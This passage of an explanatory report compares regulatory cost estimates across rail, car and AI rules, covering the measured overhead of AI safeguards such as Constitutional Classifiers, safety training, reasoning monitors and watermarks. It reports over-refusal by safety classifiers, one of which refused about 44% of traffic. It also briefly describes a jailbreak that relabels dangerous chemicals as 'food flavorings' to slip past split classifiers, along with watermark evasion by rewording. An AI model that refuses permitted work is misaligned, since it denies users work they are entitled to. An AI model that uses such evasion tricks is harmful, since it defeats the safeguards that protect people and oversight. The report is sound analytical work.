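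Railroads had also been more enthusiastic about the brakes before they became compulsory. *First Train in U.S. with New Braking System Operates Over Norfolk Southern*, a company announcement reposted by Thomasnet, promoted their potential to cut stopping distances by up to 60%. Booz Allen Hamilton (2006), a consulting firm working for the rail regulator, said the benefits appeared to justify the investment if railroads began with heavily used trains whose cars stay together. The industry later questioned how effective the brakes were.

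These accounts were about different uses, although they resemble a firm telling different audiences different things. Norfolk Southern ran one coal train back and forth between mines and a power station, where the same cars could earn back the investment quickly. The company's announcement was also about performance, so it can't show whether the industry later inflated the cost.

### The $2 trillion total

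Opponents of regulation also use estimates of its total cost. During his 2016 campaign, Donald Trump said that excessive regulation cost the American economy $2 trillion a year. After taking office, he ordered agencies to repeal two rules for every new one and to fully offset the new rule's cost. The House of Representatives had also put the annual cost of regulation as high as $1.88 to $2.03 trillion in a resolution proposing new limits on it.

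*The Faux Scholarship Foundation of the Regulatory Rollback Movement* (Parker, 2019) traced the House's figures to two reports by matching their digits. Mark and Nicole Crain estimated $2.028 trillion in a 2014 study for the National Association of Manufacturers. Clyde Wayne Crews estimated $1.885 trillion in his annual survey of federal regulation.

The Crains calculated their total mainly from a regression rather than by adding up the cost of individual rules. The regression compared countries' economic output with an index of how they regulate business, which was based partly on opinion surveys. It produced $1.448 trillion, about 71% of the total. The Crains then added estimates for environmental and workplace rules, tax paperwork and homeland security.

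Parker, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, argues that the regression was badly specified and that opinion polls are a poor substitute for measured costs. For example, if executives in prosperous countries tend to rate their governments well whatever the rules cost, the regression would attribute prosperity to light regulation when it has other causes. Small errors also become huge sums, because 1% of American output in 2012 was about $160 billion.

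Crews put the cost of economic regulation at $399 billion, more than $1 trillion below the Crains' figure for what Parker treats as the same category. The two totals are close only because Crews's estimates for other categories were higher, so they don't confirm each other.

Parker also found that neither study was transparent enough for others to reproduce, and he concluded that the total cost of regulation is "unknown, unknowable, and unnecessary to sound regulatory policy". If he is right, nobody can prove that $2 trillion overstates the cost, or say by how much. According to Public Citizen, the Office of Management and Budget conceded in 2003 that the true totals for both costs and benefits could easily be ten or more times what it had reported. Even an accurate total cost would be a poor argument for repeal, because it leaves out the rules' benefits and doesn't show which rules cost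 too much.

Parker calls the studies "bogus" and offers to help readers spot "similar deceptions". He shows that the $2 trillion figure is poorly supported and that its sponsors had an interest in a high number. But he sees no reason to doubt that many people campaigning for repeal sincerely believe it. He gives no evidence that the Crains or Crews expected a lower answer, so his critique shows bad method but not deliberate inflation.

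### Admissions and missing documents

An industry group came close to admitting deliberate inflation during hearings on OSHA's 1977 proposal for a general policy on chemicals that cause cancer. Public Citizen reports that the American Industrial Health Council based its cost estimate on seven chemicals, out of thousands suspected of causing cancer, and chose them to show the maximum burden. Its estimate for pesticides relied on eight products that made up 6% of the market. Under cross-examination, the council admitted that different cases could have produced different costs.

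An estimator can deliberately produce a high figure by choosing the most expensive cases. Suppose 1,000 chemicals cost an average of $1 million each to control, but the seven in the sample average $5 million. Scaling up from the sample gives $5 billion instead of $1 billion, although every figure in the sample is correct. This is deceptive if the estimator presents the result as typical, but not if it is labelled as an upper bound. The council conceded that its choice of cases mattered, but that does not amount to admitting that it expected the true cost to be lower.

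OSHA's hearings allowed opponents to question the estimators directly, which isn't possible when a regulator only collects written comments. Confidentiality also makes estimates hard to check. When NHTSA studied the cost of advanced airbags, GM and Ford gave it their plans in confidence, so outsiders couldn't compare what the companies told the agency with their public statements about new technology. GAO addressed a similar problem in 2016, when it recommended that the Department of Transportation make railroads collect and share data on electronic brakes if the department adopted a new requirement.

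Even complete access to a company's files might not show whether it deliberately inflated an estimate. If several people each added a little, none of them had to write down a lower total. Incriminating documents that do exist may stay private unless they come out in a lawsuit, as Ford's fuel-fire memo did, or in a leak, as the airbag memo did.

The lack of such documents is therefore weak evidence of honesty. Suppose 40 out of 100 overestimates were deliberate, and each had a 2% chance of being proved deliberate by a document that became public. The chance that no such document would emerge is 0.98^40, or about 45%.

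Overestimates are much better documented than any intent to inflate them. Harrington and colleagues counted 12 overestimates of unit cost among 25 rules but did not investigate motives. Abeles concluded that carmakers' airbag forecasts were sometimes deliberately too high, and the health council chose cases that would show a heavy burden. These are the strongest signs of intent among the cases here, but neither includes a record of an estimator privately expecting a lower cost, and the evidence on Ford's fuel-fire memo, the brake repeal and the $2 trillion total doesn't either.

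## Measured costs of technical safeguards in AI systems

AI developers can come close to measuring a safeguard's effect directly by sending the same queries through a model with the safeguard on and then off. The difference is the safety overhead, which is the extra compute, delay, refusals or lost capability that the safeguard causes. It is also called the alignment tax or safety tax, especially when the loss is in capability. Railways could not make this comparison for train control, because nobody could run the same railway with and without it.

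| Part of the overhead | How to measure it | What can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Added compute | Extra processing as a share of what the unguarded model uses | The price of the guarded model and the length of conversations |
| Delay | Time until the first word appears, and until the answer is complete | Whether the safeguard checks text as the model writes it or waits for the end |
| Wrongly refused requests | Share of harmless requests refused, minus the share the unguarded model refuses | Which topics the safeguard covers and who the users are |
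| Lost capability | Test scores with and without the safeguard | The choice of tests and of comparison model |
| Staff time | Hours spent building, testing and maintaining the safeguard | How many queries share the cost |

Staff time is easy to leave out of cost estimates because it is a fixed cost and doesn't show up in the price of a query. Suppose a safeguard needs a team costing $10 million a year, and each conversation costs 7 cents to run (both figures are invented). The team adds 14% to running costs for a developer with a billion conversations a year, but only 0.14% for one with 100 billion. Small AI developers, like carmakers with short production runs, therefore have fewer units to spread the fixed cost over.

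### How Anthropic arrived at 23.7%

The best-documented example is a safeguard Anthropic developed for its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes separate AI models that screen users' prompts and Claude's answers, and block conversations about subjects such as making chemical weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The classifiers are called constitutional because Anthropic generated their training examples from a set of written rules, or constitution.

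The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because its designers had put protection ahead of everything else. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Sharma and colleagues calculated the 23.7% from token counts and Anthropic's public prices, not from actual spending. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from real traffic, which averaged 19,323 input tokens (words or pieces of words) and 607 output tokens. The guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so an average exchange cost about 6.7 cents. The classifiers were versions of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which cost $0.80 per million input tokens. Together they read all 19,930 tokens for about 1.6 cents, roughly 24% of the cost of the exchange.

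Changing one assumption at a time in the same calculation gives very different answers.

| Assumption | Overhead |
|---|---|
| As published | About 24% |
| The guarded model costs five times as much | About 5% |
| The classifiers are as expensive as the guarded model | About 89% |
| Conversations have 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out | About 9% |

The last row differs so much because the classifiers' cost comes from reading text, while most of the cost of a short conversation comes from generating text. Public prices include a profit margin, so the percentage reflects Anthropic's real costs only if the margin is similar on both models.

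The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The constitution used in that test covered only chemical weapons. With a broader constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. Users with chemistry questions were refused more often than average.

### What made the successor cheaper

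In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published a year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a system that cost a small fraction as much. They developed it in three steps, the first of which raised the cost.

The original classifiers checked questions and answers separately, which attackers exploited. Some told Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer would look harmless without the question. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks both sides of the conversation. This required a larger model to check the answers and raised the cost by half.

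Anthropic next built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a larger one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on similar work for Google's models, traces the idea to a 2001 object detection system that rejected most images with a first layer that took little compute. Together, the cascade and a newer classifier cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The newer classifier alone accounted for a factor of three, so much of the saving came from ordinary progress in models and software.

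The last step replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers Claude already computes as it writes. An earlier post by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had found that such probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra computation. For one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

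Replacing the small classifier with a probe cuts compute about eightfold. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the small one uses about a third of a unit. The cascade ran the small classifier on all traffic and sent about 10% to the large one, so it used 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units per conversation. The probe uses almost no compute and sends 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, for a total of about 0.055 units.

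| System | Compute cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both sides | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

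Anthropic's headline claim of a fortyfold cost reduction is relative to the system in the second row, which cost more than the one it replaced. Relative to the system in the first row, the cost fell about 29-fold.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the overhead of the new classifiers at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the old ones. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the model changed as well as the classifiers. The old figure was for Sonnet, and the new one is for Claude Opus 4.0, whose list price was five times as high. On Opus, the old classifiers would have added only about 5%. If the new system costs 3.5% as much as the old one, it should add less than 0.2%. The 1% may be generous rounding or may rest on different assumptions about traffic, but Anthropic doesn't show the calculation. The new overhead is small on either figure.

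### Whether protection and refusals stayed the same

Anthropic paid people to attack each system and counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got detailed harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions. They found 13 such attacks in the original system, four of which worked on all eight questions. They found one in the final system, and it didn't work on all eight.

Protection therefore doesn't seem to have fallen, but the evidence that it improved is weaker than it looks from the rates. At the original rate, 198,000 queries would have revealed 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments. Experts working outside the paid programme broke the third system completely, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

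Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Its own table has a better comparison: the original type of system refused 0.073% of traffic and the final one 0.050%, a drop of about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so wrongful refusals should be rarer still. Anthropic measured this rate in December 2025 by running the final system in the background on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

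Neither paper gives a cost for staff time, but the first reports $95,000 in payments to attackers, who spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the prototype. Attackers spent another 1,736 hours on the second system.

If a regulator had considered requiring such classifiers in early 2025, 23.7% would have been the best available advance estimate of the added compute. A year later that estimate would have been far too high, though nobody had inflated it. If anything, Anthropic had a motive to report a low figure, since it uses these safeguards and argues that they are practical. Outside groups, including British and American government institutes, tested versions of the system by attacking them, but the compute figures come from Anthropic.

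The cost of this safeguard fell by about 97% in a year, much faster than the cost of car safety devices. Engineers could redesign it without retooling a factory, and the version they started with did a lot of unnecessary work.

Other companies report less about these costs. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about AI chips that compares safeguard costs, Google combined a probe with its Gemini 2.5 Flash model and detected misuse better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. OpenAI monitors every use of tools by GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model, for signs that the model is pursuing goals its users didn't set. OpenAI says this monitoring has a significant compute cost but doesn't give a percentage. Screening with little compute may be harder for tool use, because a model can do harm through a long series of steps that each look ordinary.

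### Reasoning lost through safety training

Unlike classifiers, safety training changes the model itself and can make it worse at other tasks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea of this "alignment tax" to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. Later work found that training on human feedback could weaken translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Those results came from much older models, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

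Newer studies look at reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax* (2025), researchers first trained models to reason, which made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. They then trained the models on examples of safe behaviour, which restored safety but lowered accuracy on three reasoning tests.

One set of examples, DirectRefusal, restored more safety than another, SafeChain, but also reduced the models' accuracy more. The researchers concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, but only for the training order they had used, reasoning first and then safety.

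Other researchers have since tried to reduce the loss. Some generate better safety examples with an existing reasoning model, and others freeze the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. Another group found that safety examples with shorter reasoning did less damage. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) proposed selecting training problems of moderate difficulty and rewarding answers that a program can check, to improve safety without reducing general ability. The number of competing methods suggests that the size of the loss depends heavily on how developers train the model. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some loss remained even after earlier fixes.

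The definition matters as well. The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which rules out a tax of zero by definition. *SAVeR²* has a more useful version:

safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it

The tax is the drop in a model's score after safety training, or zero if the score stays the same or rises. Suppose a model scores 70% on a maths test before safety training and 66% afterwards, a tax of 4 points. If the developer could have reached 72% by putting the same effort into more maths training, the safe model scores 6 points less than it could have. If a better safety method brings the safe model to 71%, the tax is zero, although the model still scores a point less than it could have. This is the baseline problem again, because the score before safety training is easy to measure but the score the model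 would otherwise have reached isn't.

A lower score can also have more than one cause. A model that refuses a harmless chemistry question gets no marks for it, even if it could have answered correctly. Better reasoning wouldn't recover those marks, but training the model to refuse less might.

Most of this evidence comes from researchers who retrained open models, such as the DeepSeek model in *Safety Tax*. Only the company behind a commercial model like Claude or ChatGPT can run the same test on it, because outsiders have no copy from before its safety training.

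### Keeping reasoning readable

Monitoring of the kind OpenAI does works better if a model's written reasoning shows what the model is doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring this by whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. These measures don't test whether the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

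Readable reasoning can take more compute, because a model might reach the same answer faster in shorthand that no person could follow. A developer could also make reasoning more readable by choosing a smaller model that has to write out more of its steps. Suppose a large model answers a question in 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, and a smaller one needs 5,000 tokens at $3 per million (again, invented figures). The large model's answer costs 1 cent and the smaller model's costs 1.5 cents, so the more readable option costs 50% more. The user also waits longer unless the smaller model writes at least five times as fast.

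Measuring the full performance loss from requiring readability also takes a comparison model. A developer would have to train a second model with no regard for readability and see how much better it performed. That would be expensive and would produce the kind of model the developer was trying to avoid.

### A watermark that users can't see

Some safeguards, such as text watermarking, cost almost nothing to run but still worry companies because customers might dislike them. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words that lets a detector recognise the text later.

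*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermarking method. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. SynthID-Text uses a secret key and the previous four tokens to give each candidate a set of random scores of 0 or 1. It then draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, in which the higher score wins and ties are settled at random. Watermarked text therefore has higher scores than chance would produce, and anyone with the key can check this without running the model.

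The tournament doesn't have to change how often the model uses each word. Suppose the model would pick "big" 70% of the time and "large" 30%. Two random draws are both "big" 49% of the time, and one of each 42% of the time. In a mixed pair, each word is equally likely to have the better score, so "big" wins half of those, which adds 21%. Its total is still 70%.

That holds on average over all the possible random scores, but the watermark makes repeated answers to the same question less varied. Using more than two candidates in each match makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers quality. To save time, companies often have a small model draft text for a large one to check. Adding a watermark to this process can either slow it down or make the watermark harder to detect.

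Google tested whether watermarking reduced quality in real use by comparing watermarked and ordinary answers among nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot. It measured quality by how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Dathathri and colleagues concluded that the watermark had not reduced quality, and Google put it into Gemini.

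### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI also had a text watermark but didn't release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the watermark had been ready for about a year. According to The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT*, the reported reason was an internal survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. OpenAI conducted its surveys in April 2023, according to the Journal's report as quoted by Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI. In another of these surveys, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one.

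OpenAI was concerned about evasion as well as losing users. In a statement quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, the company said the watermark was very accurate but that people could weaken it by translating the text or having another system reword it.

Google's test and OpenAI's survey measured different things, so the first doesn't refute the second. Google tested whether people liked an answer less when it contained a pattern they couldn't see. OpenAI asked whether people would use a product less if they knew that others could identify its text. A student who hands in essays written by ChatGPT might think the watermarked ones are excellent but stop using ChatGPT because a teacher could identify them.

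The survey is also a poor measure of the loss. People don't always do what they tell a survey, and "less" could mean a little less or a lot less. If 30% of users cut their use by a tenth, total use falls by about 3%, compared with 15% if they cut it by half. Some would have moved to a rival without a watermark, which would cost OpenAI more than it would cost society. And if a watermarking rule is meant to expose undisclosed AI writing, a regulator may consider it a benefit when people who relied on hiding it leave.

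### The European marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required providers in its market to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to Hamit's *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December. That grace period has now ended, as Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) reported the next day, and the duty covers all providers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

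The companies report very low direct costs. Anthropic says its watermark has no practical effect on quality and won't make Claude more expensive, because it adds no tokens. Critics argued that any influence on word choice must make writing worse. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters set the length threshold at 200 tokens, about 150 words, after discussing it with major providers.

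OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark ChatGPT's text in the EU over the following weeks. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026), OpenAI found little or no change in its benchmark results and said the watermark hadn't affected speed or how answers read. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but the results agree with Google's.

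The cost is low partly because the requirement is modest. With a target of 1% false alarms, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It found the watermark far less often in passages on subjects like mathematics, where there is less choice of words. Replacing a quarter of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 17%. A watermark that survived heavy editing might need a stronger pattern, and the same tests can't show how that would affect quality.

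The fear of losing users remains untested, but OpenAI could test it because it watermarks ChatGPT only in the EU and can compare how use changes there and elsewhere. Anthropic, by contrast, applies its watermark to new models worldwide, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*. OpenAI's comparison would probably understate the loss of users its survey asked about, because Europeans can no longer avoid watermarks by switching to another law-abiding provider, and many won't know the watermark exists.

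## Cost arguments over AI laws and inside AI companies

Most AI laws require companies to write documents, assess risks and sometimes hire auditors, rather than to run a particular classifier or watermark. The cost comes mainly from staff time and delay, which estimators can't measure by switching a safeguard off and on. They therefore multiply a unit cost by the number of firms or systems affected, a method much like the one used for car safety rules.

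### The €31 billion claim about the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The Commission drew its cost figures from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), led by Andrea Renda and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The researchers estimated that, for a typical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, meeting five requirements would cost €29,277, or about 17% of the development cost.

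The Commission published a much lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000 for the same €170,000 system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. It counted human oversight separately, as a cost to the system's users. Without oversight, the CEPS total is still about €21,500, so most of the gap has another cause, probably that the Commission left out work it expected firms to do anyway.

In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation claimed that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The center belongs to a think tank whose funders include technology companies. Three of the CEPS researchers replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the center had misused their study. The study's 17% estimate of added costs applied only to firms that weren't already doing any of the required work, and only to high-risk systems, which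 the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of all AI applications.

If the center applied the 17% to all AI spending, correcting the first mistake alone would reduce the €31 billion estimate to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion. Subtracting work that firms already do would lower it further.

The center also warned that a small business with one high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000. That is close to the study's highest estimate for setting up a quality management system (€330,000) plus a year's maintenance (€71,400). But a firm can use one quality management system for all its products, and many medical device makers, for example, already have one.

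The reply shows that the €31 billion figure didn't follow from the study, but it doesn't establish what the Act will cost or whether the center knew its figure was too high. Anyone could check the claim because the study was public. The 2021 estimates are also of little use for judging costs for the most advanced AI models, because legislators added most of the rules for those models later.

### What the 2026 delay saves

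Nobody can yet compare these estimates with the actual cost of complying, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review reported that a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force in July 2026. The amendments delayed the duties for uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

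When the Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, it said its digital package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The figure covers changes to rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity as well as AI, so it isn't an estimate of what the delay alone would save.

How much a delay saves depends on whether the cost recurs. Postponing a one-time cost of €30,000 by 16 months saves a firm about €1,200 at a 3% discount rate, or €2,600 at 7%. With a cost of €71,400 a year, the same delay saves about €95,000, because the firm never pays for those 16 months. A firm that had already prepared for August 2026 gets none of its spending back. Delay can also keep firms from wasting money on preparing too early, since the technical standards they were supposed to follow weren't ready.

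### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy agency has adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology to make important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, housing or credit. Businesses must tell people about the technology and, in many cases, let them opt out. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) sets out the first official cost estimate. Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation.

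The estimate covered a package of privacy rules, with an estimated total cost of about $3.4 billion in the first year. Only $835 million of that was for automated decisions. The largest item, $2.0 billion, was for cybersecurity audits.

The agency's economists got $835 million by assuming that each business would need 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time, at $91.14 an hour. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy law used such technology, so they averaged three scenarios in which 25%, 50% or 100% of those businesses had to comply.

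The agency then narrowed the rules, partly by leaving out technology that only assists a human decision-maker. CalMatters, a news organisation, reported in May 2025 that the agency's staff now expected a first-year cost of $143 million, and that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

| Estimate | Businesses that must comply | Average cost per business | First-year cost |
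|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30,524 (average of three scenarios) | $27,342 | $835 million |
| Revised | 5,233 (10% of 52,326) | $27,342 | $143 million |

The second row is a reconstruction, but it matches the published total almost exactly. If it is right, the whole 83% fall came from covering fewer businesses, and the estimated cost per business didn't change. In that case, the lower figure isn't evidence that the first estimate was too high, because most of the apparent saving came from requiring less, as with fuel tank inerting.

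Rinehart argued that the first estimate was too low. He objected that the economists had averaged the scenarios without also estimating the cost of full compliance. He also pointed out that small firms would have to hire consultants at much higher rates. A risk assessment would cost $6,768 in-house under the official assumptions and $17,760 with a consultant at $148 an hour.

His own ten-year totals seem to be about ten times too high. He uses the official figures to put the discounted cost of the automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion. Those figures are $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million a year afterwards, which come to $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion at his 2% discount rate. His total for risk assessments is too high by the same factor. This looks accidental, since he published the inputs needed to spot it, but the totals would badly mislead a legislator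 who read nothing else.

### Asking language models to estimate hours

Rinehart also tried a new estimation method, asking the AI chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours a company would need to comply. He tested them on two of the California rules and on a federal proposal that would have required developers of very powerful models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

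| First-year hours per company | Official | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 400–580 for Claude and Grok together | See Claude | 90–250 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–640 | 480–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reporting | 333 | 1,140 | 380 | 280 |

Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" and that official estimates were probably too low. For later years, all three models predicted more hours than California had. But for the first year, ChatGPT's ranges overlapped the official figures for both California rules, and its estimate for the federal rule was lower than the official one.

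The official federal figure is also a weak benchmark. The Commerce Department estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for "between zero and 15 companies", and Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours each. Dividing by five would give 1,000, close to Claude's answer. Industry groups said 5,000 hours was far too low. But the proposal rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so nobody has an actual cost to compare with these figures.

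Even if all three models had agreed, their agreement would have been weak evidence of the real hours. Their developers trained them on much of the same text, which probably includes official estimates and industry complaints about those estimates. Rinehart also asked each model to play a compliance officer, who may see more work in a rule than a chief executive would.

The value of several estimates depends on how independent their errors are. If each has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n estimates has an error with standard deviation

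σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Averaging three estimates reduces the typical error by 42% if their errors are independent, but by only 7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that every model shares. To find out whether models can estimate compliance costs, a researcher would have to test them on rules whose actual costs are known but don't appear in their training data.

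In a second test, described in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) asked four of the models about AB 1018, a broader bill on automated decisions. Their estimates of the ten-year cost to one company ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave higher cost estimates for developers than for the businesses using their systems, while Grok gave higher estimates for the businesses.

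Some of the models' arithmetic was also wrong, as Rinehart noted. Grok listed four kinds of staff whose wages, in the proportions it gave, average about $80 an hour, but it used $65 and $70 in its calculations.

Rinehart then multiplied these costs by the number of businesses in the affected industries and got totals that could reach the trillions, even if only 5% of businesses had to comply. At $4 million per company, a total of $1 trillion would require 250,000 companies, almost five times as many as California's privacy law covers. He acknowledged that his totals were sure to be higher than the real impact, because he had to match specific types of business to much broader industry categories. He still called the bill's price tag "staggering".

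The same method gives a modest cost for laws on the largest AI developers. Rinehart's models estimated that New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, would take a developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, even the higher figure comes to $562,000. That is about 0.1% of annual revenue for a company at the final law's $500 million revenue threshold.

### No official figure for developers' costs

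California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. Legislators had official estimates of the law's cost to the state, but the main fiscal analyses did not estimate its cost to developers.

The California Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025) reported in August that the state's Justice Department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight staff. Planning a public computing cluster would cost another $2.5 million. The committee also listed possible court and enforcement costs but couldn't say how large they would be.

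In September, legislators amended the bill to send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the Attorney General. The final summary from the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) still gave the August estimate. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the governor's budget later proposed $618,000 a year for the emergency office, an expense the earlier analysis had missed because the amendments came so late. The budget also proposed $2.1 million a year for the Justice Department, which still wanted eight staff.

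The proposed annual cost to the state was therefore $2.7 million, about a third more than the estimate legislators had seen. Harrington and colleagues thought that outdated estimates usually make rules look too expensive, because regulators soften a rule but keep the old figure. Here, the bill had become weaker overall, but the old figure was too low.

Supporters of SB 53 argued that it would add little burden beyond what developers already did voluntarily. If a developer would have published the same safety plan anyway, the law adds almost no expense, but also little safety. Both the cost and the safety benefit would rise if the developer later wanted to weaken or drop a voluntary practice that the law requires.

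### Audits dropped in California and kept in Illinois

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own safety plans. By September, legislators had removed this requirement. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns" but gave no estimate of what the audits would have cost.

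Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the $100 million threshold was already meant to avoid overburdening small startups. A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to deal with a fixed cost. If an audit costs $3 million (an invented figure), it takes 3% of revenue from a company earning $100 million, 0.6% from one earning $500 million, and 0.006% from one earning $50 billion. The same reasoning makes it harder to argue that audits would be too expensive for the largest developers.

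*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a similar retreat in New York. The first version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. In Europe, a voluntary code for advanced models calls for outside evaluation but excuses developers that cannot find qualified evaluators. A shortage of evaluators could also make mandatory audits expensive at first, when many developers would compete for a few auditors.

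In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The House had passed the bill 110 to 0. The audits begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Illinois legislators don't seem to have had an official cost estimate either. The bill history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which runs to the end of May 2026, lists no fiscal note, the state's usual estimate of how a bill would affect its own budget. The law also charges large developers a fee, which is easier to measure than the staff time they spend helping auditors.

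From 2028, auditors' invoices in Illinois could give a good idea of what California's dropped audit requirement would have cost, since many of the same developers operate in both states. Such evidence is usually missing when legislators drop a requirement. The comparison will be imperfect because the two states' audit rules differ in detail and prices may change by 2030. It also won't show whether opponents in California overestimated the cost unless they gave a figure at the time.

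### What developers reveal about testing costs

AI developers publish long reports on how they test new models but seldom say how much the testing costs. The available figures cover different parts of the work.

Running standard tests can be cheap. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had spent $2,767 to run OpenAI's o1 through seven tests. Testing the older GPT-4o, which generates far less text before answering, had cost $109. These tests measured general ability, and the figures reflect OpenAI's public token prices. Safety testing also needs specialists to design dangerous tasks, attack the model's safeguards and interpret the results, and token prices don't cover that work.

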